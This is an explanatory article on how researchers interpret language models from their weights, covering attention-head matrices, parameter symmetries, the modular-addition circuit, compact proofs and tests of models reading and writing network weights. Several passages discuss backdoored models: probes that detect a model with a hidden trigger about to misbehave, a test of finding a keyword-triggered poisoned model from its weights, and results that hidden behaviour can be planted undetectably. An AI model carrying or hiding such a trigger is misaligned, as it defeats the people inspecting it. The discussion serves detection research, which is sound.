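# How the weights of large language models are used to explain their behaviour

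## What a language model's weights are and how they are studied

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's computation is a long series of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers in it, called weights or parameters, are the same for every text. A large model has billions of them, and training sets them through many small adjustments that each slightly improve the predictions. The other numbers, called activations, change with every word of the text.

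Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so what each one does isn't known in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of how a model computes its output, through its activations and the parameters that produce them. Much of this research involves recording activations on sample texts. Researchers who take a weight-based approach start instead from the fixed weights and try to determine how much of the model's behaviour the weights can explain.

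### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In these models, the name "Ralph" is one token when it follows a space, but two ("R" and "alph") when it doesn't.

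The embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, the vector has 768 entries. It starts off a running vector at each position in the text, the residual stream. Twelve layers follow, each with a set of attention heads and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Every component multiplies the residual stream by some of its weights to get its input, which researchers call reading, and adds its result back in, which they call writing. Nothing overwrites the stream, so the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

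$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

(GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position itself.) The unembedding matrix turns this final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1.

Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, usually four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its output weights to the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, by Elhage and colleagues' count.

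| Quantity | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $W_E$, unembedding $W_U$ | weight | token to vector, vector to logits |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$ of a head | weight | make queries, keys, values and the head's output |
| Input and output weights of a neuron | weight | set when it fires and what it writes |
| Residual stream $x$ | activation | running sum at each position |
| Queries, keys, values | activation | a head's intermediate vectors |
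| Attention pattern $A$ | activation | how much each position draws on each earlier one |
| Neuron activation | activation | how strongly a neuron fires |

With no layers, a transformer is the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. The same product is also one term in every larger transformer. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often covers pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

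Layer normalisation is a recurring complication in studying weights. The model normalises the residual stream before each component reads from it. Researchers can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but a single scaling factor remains, and it depends on the input.

### The QK and OV matrices

A head computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ at that position and every earlier one. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, divided by a constant, scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern $A_{ij}$. The head then computes value vectors $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages them with the weights $A_{ij}$, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream.

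Substituting the definitions removes the intermediate vectors. The score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, and the contribution of position $j$ to the output is $A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$. Two products therefore fix everything the head does:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it writes to the stream when it attends to them. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64, because queries, keys and values have only 64 entries. A head's queries, keys and values can therefore each depend on at most 64 independent directions of the stream.

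### Why a single entry can mean nothing

It would be natural to study a head by opening $W_Q$ and looking for large numbers. This doesn't work. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $M^{-\top} W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse. The product is then

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

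and every attention score is what it was before. The simplest case doubles all the query weights and halves all the key weights. Other choices of $M$ mix the rows together, so that an entry of 0.3 can become 0 or 40 while the model's behaviour stays identical. The same trick works between $W_V$ and $W_O$. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, given full-rank matrices and distinct heads, such changes of basis account for all the functionally equivalent weights of an attention layer, leaving aside the order of the heads. So the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the things to interpret, and the separate factors are not.

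Ignoring this can cause practical problems. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled queries against keys in trained models and checked that the predictions had not changed. Kim then ranked the heads by the size of their gradients (how fast the model's error changes as the weights change), a common way to decide which heads to delete. In the most extreme of 14 comparisons, on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the two versions of the model produced lists of 22 heads to delete that differed in four heads. Accuracy was 94.84% after deleting the heads on one list and 50.92%, roughly what guessing would give, after deleting those on the other.

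Many recent models restrict the choice of $M$, but not enough to make the individual entries meaningful. Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which rules out most choices of $M$, although rescaling still works. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so they must also share $M$.

MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons receive inputs of 3 and −2, and the function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The outputs are 3 and 0. Now mix the inputs into their sum and difference, 1 and 5. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so undoing the mix afterwards gives 3 and −2 instead of 3 and 0. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes that still preserve such a layer's output: reordering the neurons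 and, for functions like ReLU, rescaling a neuron's input weights against its output weights. The gated MLPs of Llama-style models allow a similar rescaling. A neuron therefore keeps its identity, unlike row 12 of a query matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

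### Features, superposition and virtual weights

Even a neuron with a fixed identity can be hard to explain, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property of the input. For example, adding a certain direction to a chat model's residual stream makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing that direction makes it comply with harmful ones.

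Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. These features overlap, so when one is active at strength 1, a readout for either of the others gives −0.5. With hundreds of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, and they do little harm if few features are active at once. Dimensions are certainly scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by a hundred to one. Still, Barez and colleagues classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and the methods that extract features can find interpretable ones even where there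 is no superposition.

Components communicate only by adding to the residual stream and reading from it, so one can calculate a connection, called a virtual weight, between two components that are layers apart. If a neuron in layer 3 has output weights $w$ and a neuron in layer 9 has input weights $r$, the virtual weight between them is $r \cdot w$. If it is 0.8, an activation of 2 in the earlier neuron adds 1.6 to the later neuron's input, before normalisation. Virtual weights can be misleading when there is superposition, since some, called interference weights, are nonzero only because directions overlap.

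### Taking matrices apart and measuring damage

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$ and outputs that amount along the direction $u_i$, scaled by the strength $\sigma_i$. For instance, a matrix with strengths 3 and 0.1 triples the part of the input along one direction and shrinks the part along the other to a tenth. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, which is one reason researchers also train other decompositions, whose rank-one pieces are called subcomponents.

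Researchers test whether a weight or component matters by removing it, or fixing its output at a constant such as its average, and seeing what changes. This is called ablation. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), Wang froze thirty heads of GPT-2 small at their average outputs, which eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated string of random tokens. Freezing random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, eliminated a median of 1.9%. Without that comparison, the first figure would be hard to interpret, because freezing any thirty heads might impair copying. It is even harder to interpret an ablation that changes nothing, because the component may be useless or another may have done the same job.

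Researchers usually measure the damage from ablation in two ways. The first is the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. The second is KL divergence, $\sum p \ln (p/q)$, which compares the probabilities that the original model ($p$) and the ablated model ($q$) give to every possible next token. If the original model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens and the ablated model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 nats. KL divergence detects some changes that the loss does not, such as a shift among the wrong tokens while the right one keeps its probability.

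### What a probe shows, and what weights add

The most familiar way to study the inside of a model uses its activations. Researchers train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on these activations to predict some property of the text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. It works on activations from the early and middle layers, so those layers already contain information about truth in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

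But the probe is separate from the model, which may never use the information the probe finds. That information could be left over from an earlier step, or the probe could rely on something that merely correlates with truth. A more powerful probe makes the problem worse because it may learn the task itself, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. These limitations matter little if the aim is detection. Barez and colleagues cite simple probes that detected almost perfectly when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. Explaining a model's behaviour requires more than a probe. Researchers can analyse the weights to find which heads and neurons write along the direction the probe found, and which later ones read it.

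Weights are useful to study because they are the same for every input, including inputs nobody has thought to test. A complete understanding of them could, in principle, confirm that a model has or lacks a capability, whereas testing its behaviour can only confirm that it has one.

Which weights matter depends on the input. A neuron's output weights might strongly favour "Obama", but they have no effect on text where the neuron does not fire. Similarly, a head's OV matrix might copy names perfectly, but this is irrelevant wherever the head attends to something else. As Wang puts it, weights show the channels a model permits, not the traffic on them. Explaining behaviour from weights therefore also requires some knowledge of the activations.

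### The kinds of evidence

In very small models, researchers can sometimes multiply out the weights and read the whole algorithm. Without running a larger model, they can read only parts of it, such as an attention head's matrices or a neuron's weights. AI systems have also begun to read weights. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights alone, but used code and repeated testing to edit larger language models, and critics have questioned how much the raw weights helped it predict what an edit would do. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trained a language model to simulate toy transformers from their weights, found that the hard part was putting the steps of the computation together, not getting access to the numbers.

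Connection maps apply one score to every pair of components, hundreds of millions of pairs in GPT-2 small, so they can reveal structure that nobody was looking for. They show which components are connected, but not how much the model uses those connections when it processes text. Ablation and editing partly address this by changing weights and running the model, but their results hold only for the texts in the test.

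Other researchers look for better units than the ones the architecture supplies. Learned decomposition trains a second set of numbers to split the weight matrices into pieces that each do one job, so the result depends on how well that training went. Sparse training instead changes the model, forcing most weights to zero from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a large fraction of the parameters in such models can be explained one at a time, counting the zeros, which need no explanation. That isn't true of ordinary dense models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero.

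Finally, researchers compare the weights of one model at different points in training, most often before and after fine-tuning, the further training that gives a model a new skill or style. The difference is much smaller than the model and includes every change the extra training made. Some of these changes can be unimportant, because the components that carry out an algorithm can swap roles during training while the algorithm stays the same.

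## Small models whose algorithm can be read in full

The networks researchers have explained most completely are small and perform a single mathematical task. Researchers know the right answer to every input and can run all the inputs to check an explanation. The best-known example is modular addition, where totals wrap around to zero as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and no layer normalisation. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

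### Addition as rotation

If the 113 numbers sit evenly around a circle, adding $b$ means turning by $b$ steps. The network does something very close to this. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding matrix supplies the cosine and sine of that angle. Call the two inputs' angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP combine them:

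$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, using a third identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so the angle $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the maximum. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With $k=14$, an answer that is eight too high still scores 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency make almost exactly one turn. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is eight too high would score 1.4.

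The frequencies are visible in the weights after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one across the 113 number tokens of the embedding matrix and found that only six frequencies had appreciable size. The rest of the network used five of them. They then multiplied the MLP's output weights by the unembedding to get a single matrix from neurons to logits. This matrix could have had rank 113 but was almost exactly rank 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

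The weights showed how numbers enter the network and how answers leave it. To check the computation in between, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair of inputs and compared the activations with the formulas. Along the ten directions that the output weights use, the predicted cosines and sines of $a+b$ explained over 90% of the variance. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

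Ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, a minute improvement in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024 nats. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations gave a stronger result, raising the loss to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

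The explanation also accounted for grokking, or delayed generalisation. The network got its training examples right early on but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them suddenly jumped. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only the five frequencies, and found that this began to improve after about 1,400 passes. The rotation algorithm was developing long before it affected test accuracy, and weight decay, a training rule that favours small weights, later removed the memorised answers. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely in grokking. But Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network before they knew which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

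### How the neurons do the trigonometry

Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but they did not explain how the MLP's weights produce the cosines and sines of $a+b$. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a variant of the network whose heads always give half their attention to each number. These heads can only average the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint lies at the angle $w(a+b)/2$, so the MLP has to double this angle to get $w(a+b)$.

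In the weights, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a phase $\phi$, a fixed shift of its wave. Up to scale, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi)]$ and adds a multiple of $\cos(wc+2\phi)$ to the logit for $c$. The phase in the output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in the input weights, and the phases of different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Summing over the neurons therefore approximates an integral, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle:

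$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score from before. This account let Yip and colleagues bound the MLP's error without running every input, using an amount of computation that grows with the number of weights. The pattern held in 150 more networks. The account also explained why the network has extra frequencies at twice the main ones. They compensate for cases where $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, which puts their midpoint at the centre, where it has no angle to double.

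Researchers call the averaging method the "pizza" algorithm and the one Nanda and colleagues found the "clock" algorithm. Two transformers can learn the same sum in different ways, depending on how their attention works. Both accounts required a lot of manual work and relied on a task that one well-understood piece of mathematics solves. Ordinary language models run many circuits at once, on tasks where researchers have no known formula to look for.

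### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can fit every measurement its authors made and still be incomplete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops a stricter test. It uses a program that computes a number from a network's weights, with a proof that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The simplest such program runs the network on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the network but a great deal of computation. An explanation makes shortcuts possible, but wherever it is incomplete, the program has to assume the worst case.

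Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no MLP. Passing the token embeddings through the QK matrix gives a 64-by-64 table of attention scores. The largest singular value of this table is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. The dominant component hardly depends on the current token and rises steadily with the attended number. Each increase of one in that number multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the head attends most to the largest number. The OV matrix copies whatever the head attends to, so the model outputs the largest number.

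| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the QK table and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It works because a head's output is a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. To certify the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the program can check sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Proofs that take less computation use more of the explanation and give weaker guarantees.

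The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not exact. Replacing the QK table with its one strong piece leaves a small error. Simplifying the embedding, query and key matrices separately would take even less computation, but the proof must then allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They also found that, for the same type of proof, the guarantee was tighter in networks whose QK table was closer to a single piece. This suggests that the tightness of a bound measures how faithful an explanation is.

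Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between competing explanations. Their networks learned to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of shuffling five objects, into the single element that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weights derive from small sets of vectors that the group's operations rearrange among themselves, which both papers had missed. For one group, these vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. With this explanation, they could verify networks three times faster than by running every input, but they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object task. Using only the earlier explanations,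 they obtained no useful guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, has proposed giving up certainty for methods that apply more widely. It wants to estimate a network's behaviour by presuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they aren't. Suppose 100 unexplained errors can each be 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they add up to 10, but if they are independent the total is typically about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest using such estimates to get around the problem of compounding errors. However, an estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody has noticed.

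No one has produced a useful guarantee of this kind for a large language model. Gross and colleagues' networks had one layer and no layer normalisation. The right answer was also easy to define, whereas a proof that a chatbot is honest would first need a formal definition of honesty.

### Language models that write and read weights

In November 2026 several groups tested whether language models could do this kind of analysis themselves. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play from the network's weights alone. It could also write the weights of a game-playing network from scratch, in a single reply and without running any code. Its network for a version of the arcade game Breakout had 20,486 weights and scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network the researchers had trained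 by standard reinforcement learning.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, so Astra was not reproducing a network it had seen. Better-tuned reinforcement learning has reached about 679 on Breakout, though possibly under different scoring, so the comparison with reinforcement learning is less impressive than it looks.

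Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to translate the original written network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs show that two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. This explanation is as complete as the one for modular addition, but the network was easy to explain because Astra had designed it as a program. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights were nonzero and their median size was 0.08.

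Written networks did much worse on a task with no simple program behind it. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network scored 96.7%. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide even when the model could test and revise its work. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformers that scored 100% on 13 algorithmic tasks. The one for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaced two numbers with their difference and the smaller number, so 12 and 18 became 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6. A fresh session could rebuild all 13 transformers, with the same accuracy, from descriptions of at most 200 words. On four language tasks the written networks were cruder, and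 on one of these, detecting paraphrases, they did worse than always giving the most common answer.

### Reading networks that were trained

Explaining existing models requires reading trained weights, where the results are weaker. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 could name the game for all four trained networks in Takehi and colleagues' test, and that both fell to chance on shuffled weights. But each first-layer weight in these networks corresponds to a known board square and a labelled kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the size of these weights with three lines of code, and a person can recognise several of the games from the picture.

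Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could read more than the layout. In one, moles appear in nine holes, and the player has to stand on a mole and do nothing to hit it. Astra identified the nine holes and the game (Whac-A-Mole) every time, but concluded that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another, an asteroid dodges a spaceship's bullets, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. In the third, Astra once inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots, because a player who never leaves the middle row must use those actions for something else.

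In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, again without tools. Opus recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos of vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicle categories to different outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus found the new grouping in the weights but named the categories in their usual order, and got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were run once, and tracing so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Training and tools help. Ahmed notes that the specialised models in *Weight Oracles* simulated small transformers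 with up to 99% accuracy, using code for the steps that involve no weights.

Astra also used tools to change the behaviour of an ordinary language model. Takehi and colleagues asked it to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often got stuck repeating itself. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra used Python and 50 runs of the model to trace the loops to one direction that two MLP layers were writing, then subtracted that direction from 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. The edit raised accuracy by reducing the repetition, without adding mathematical skill, and Astra achieved almost no improvement on a model that rarely looped. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, later did the same job with a standard optimisation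 method that took minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

Finding hidden behaviour is harder than repairing a visible fault. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a keyword made it produce gibberish. Without running any code, Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added afterwards. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Its best clue was that some very rare tokens had trained embeddings, probably as a result of the gibberish.

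*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared five models on up to 42 such tasks, with scores from 0 to 1 that penalise damage to a network's other abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 for reading and 0.86 for writing, but 0.57 for repairing networks. No model scored above 0.24 for compressing a network without data. When asked to tell impossible edits from difficult ones, the Claude models did about as well as guessing.

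### Limits from theory

Some questions about weights are hard for both people and computers to answer. Take the formula "($x_1$ or not $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", where each $x$ is 0 or 1. A network can compute whether it is true by using one neuron per bracket, which outputs 1 when the bracket is false and 0 otherwise. For the first bracket, this neuron is $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The network's output is then $\text{ReLU}(1 - \text{number of false brackets})$, which is positive only if the formula is true. Anyone who could always tell from the weights whether some input makes such an output positive could also tell whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no efficient general solution unless P = NP.

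Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on every input is at least as hard. If the formula can never be true, the network always outputs 0 and an empty circuit matches it. Otherwise the circuit can't be empty, so finding the smallest one would reveal whether the formula can be true. These arguments rule out a method that is fast, exact and works on every network. They do not show that it is hard to find circuits in ordinarily trained models, or to find approximate ones.

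A model's behaviour may also have more than one correct explanation. Suppose two identical neurons feed an output that turns on when either of them fires. Deleting one doesn't change the output, so each neuron on its own is a smallest circuit, and no test of the outputs can show which is the real one. This can happen in any trained model with redundant parts. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of network can deliberately hide behaviour in them that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

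## Reading attention heads from their weights

Attention heads are among the few parts of an ordinary language model whose weights researchers can translate directly into words. The vectors in the residual stream stand for tokens at both ends of the model, so multiplying a head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables whose rows and columns are tokens. Researchers can do this without running the model on any text.

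### From a matrix to a table of tokens

Take a head in the first layer that gives all its attention to one earlier token, the source. The source's vector is still little more than its embedding $e_s$, so the head adds $W_{OV}\,e_s$ to the residual stream. If this reaches the end of the model unchanged, the logit of a token $t$ changes by $u_t \cdot W_{OV}\,e_s$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Calculating this number for every pair of tokens gives a table:

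$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

$E$ has one row per token and $U$ has one column per token. Vectors are rows in this formula, so $W_{OV}$ is the transpose of the matrix defined earlier. Each row of $M$ corresponds to a source token and each column to a possible next token. The entry where they meet is the amount, positive or negative, that the head adds to the next token's logit when it attends fully to the source token. If the largest entry in the row for "France" is in the column for "Paris", and other countries follow the same pattern, the head maps countries to their capitals.

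Copying is especially easy to recognise. Suppose a model has three tokens and a two-dimensional stream, with the embeddings cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.8, 0.6) and Paris = (−0.6, 0.8). The unembedding uses the same vectors, and the head's OV matrix doubles whatever it receives. Each entry of the table is then twice the dot product of two embeddings:

| Source | cat | dog | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
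| dog | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Paris | −1.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so any token the head attends to becomes more likely to come next. Similar tokens also become more likely, such as "dog" when the head attends to "cat". If the OV matrix multiplied its input by −2 instead, every sign would flip and the head would suppress the tokens it attends to. If it rotated its input by 90 degrees, the diagonal would be all zeros.

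With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need to summarize it. Elhage and colleagues did this with its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a token table, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. In the example, they are 4, 2 and 0, and the diagonal sums to 6. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and did a significant amount of copying. Mostly positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. A table with the rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers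 its own logit.

### Attention scores and skip-trigrams

The QK matrix gives a second table, $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$. Its rows correspond to possible current tokens and its columns to possible earlier tokens, and each entry is the score for attention from the row's token to the column's token. Entries are comparable only within a row, because adding 5 to every entry in a row doesn't change the attention after the softmax.

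In a one-layer model without MLPs, these two tables for each head and the direct table $W_U W_E$ describe nearly all of the model's computation, apart from the effect of position. Elhage and colleagues read the tables together as skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". The QK table shows that the current token B attends back to A, and the OV table shows that attending to A makes C more likely. For example, "nes" became more likely after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Some heads partly specialised in words such as "Ralph", which is a single token in some places and is split into "R" and "alph" in others. At "R", these heads attended back to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and made "alph" more likely.

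The tables also explained some strange errors. Suppose a head helps the model write both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the row for "keep" in the OV table raises "mind" and "bay". The head's effect is a product of two numbers, one depending on "keep" and the current word, the other on "keep" and the next word. Neither number depends on the current word and the next word together, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. They compared their understanding of such a model to understanding a large database, because they knew how it worked but it contained far too much for anyone to remember.

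### Tokens compete for attention

The main objection to this reading is that the softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so a token can suppress a skip-trigram it isn't part of. Suppose "keep" has a score of 3 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. "Keep" then gets 69% of the attention. Adding one more token with a score of 5 reduces that share to 11%, although the tables haven't changed.

Critics showed that this lets a one-layer model do things that no set of skip-trigrams can do. Imagine a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, in which a model has to predict the last letter. Knowing any single earlier letter leaves the odds at even. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which the letters A to D favour T over F. To get every string right, $a+c$ and $b+d$ must be positive, while $a+d$ and $b+c$ must be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to $a+b+c+d$,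 which cannot be both positive and negative. (A fixed preference for T or F shifts both totals equally, so it doesn't help.)

Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D and writes T for C or F for D. The second head attends to A if it is present and writes nothing, and otherwise writes F for C or T for D. The row for B in the first head's OV table is empty, which makes B look unimportant, even though its presence stops the head from writing T or F. In a real model, a head might similarly be limited to news articles if it attended to programming keywords and wrote nothing whenever the text was code. The critics concluded that researchers cannot understand a table entry without knowing which other tokens tend to appear with that entry's token.

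One of the framework's authors agreed that the example was instructive and described the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. The author compared attention to proteins binding to one another. A protein with a strong affinity can block a weaker one, but a table of affinities is still correct as long as readers remember the blocking. The author also defended describing a mechanism without reference to typical text, because such a description can predict what the model will do on unusual inputs. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how useful the tables are without data, which depends on how common the competition is in real models.

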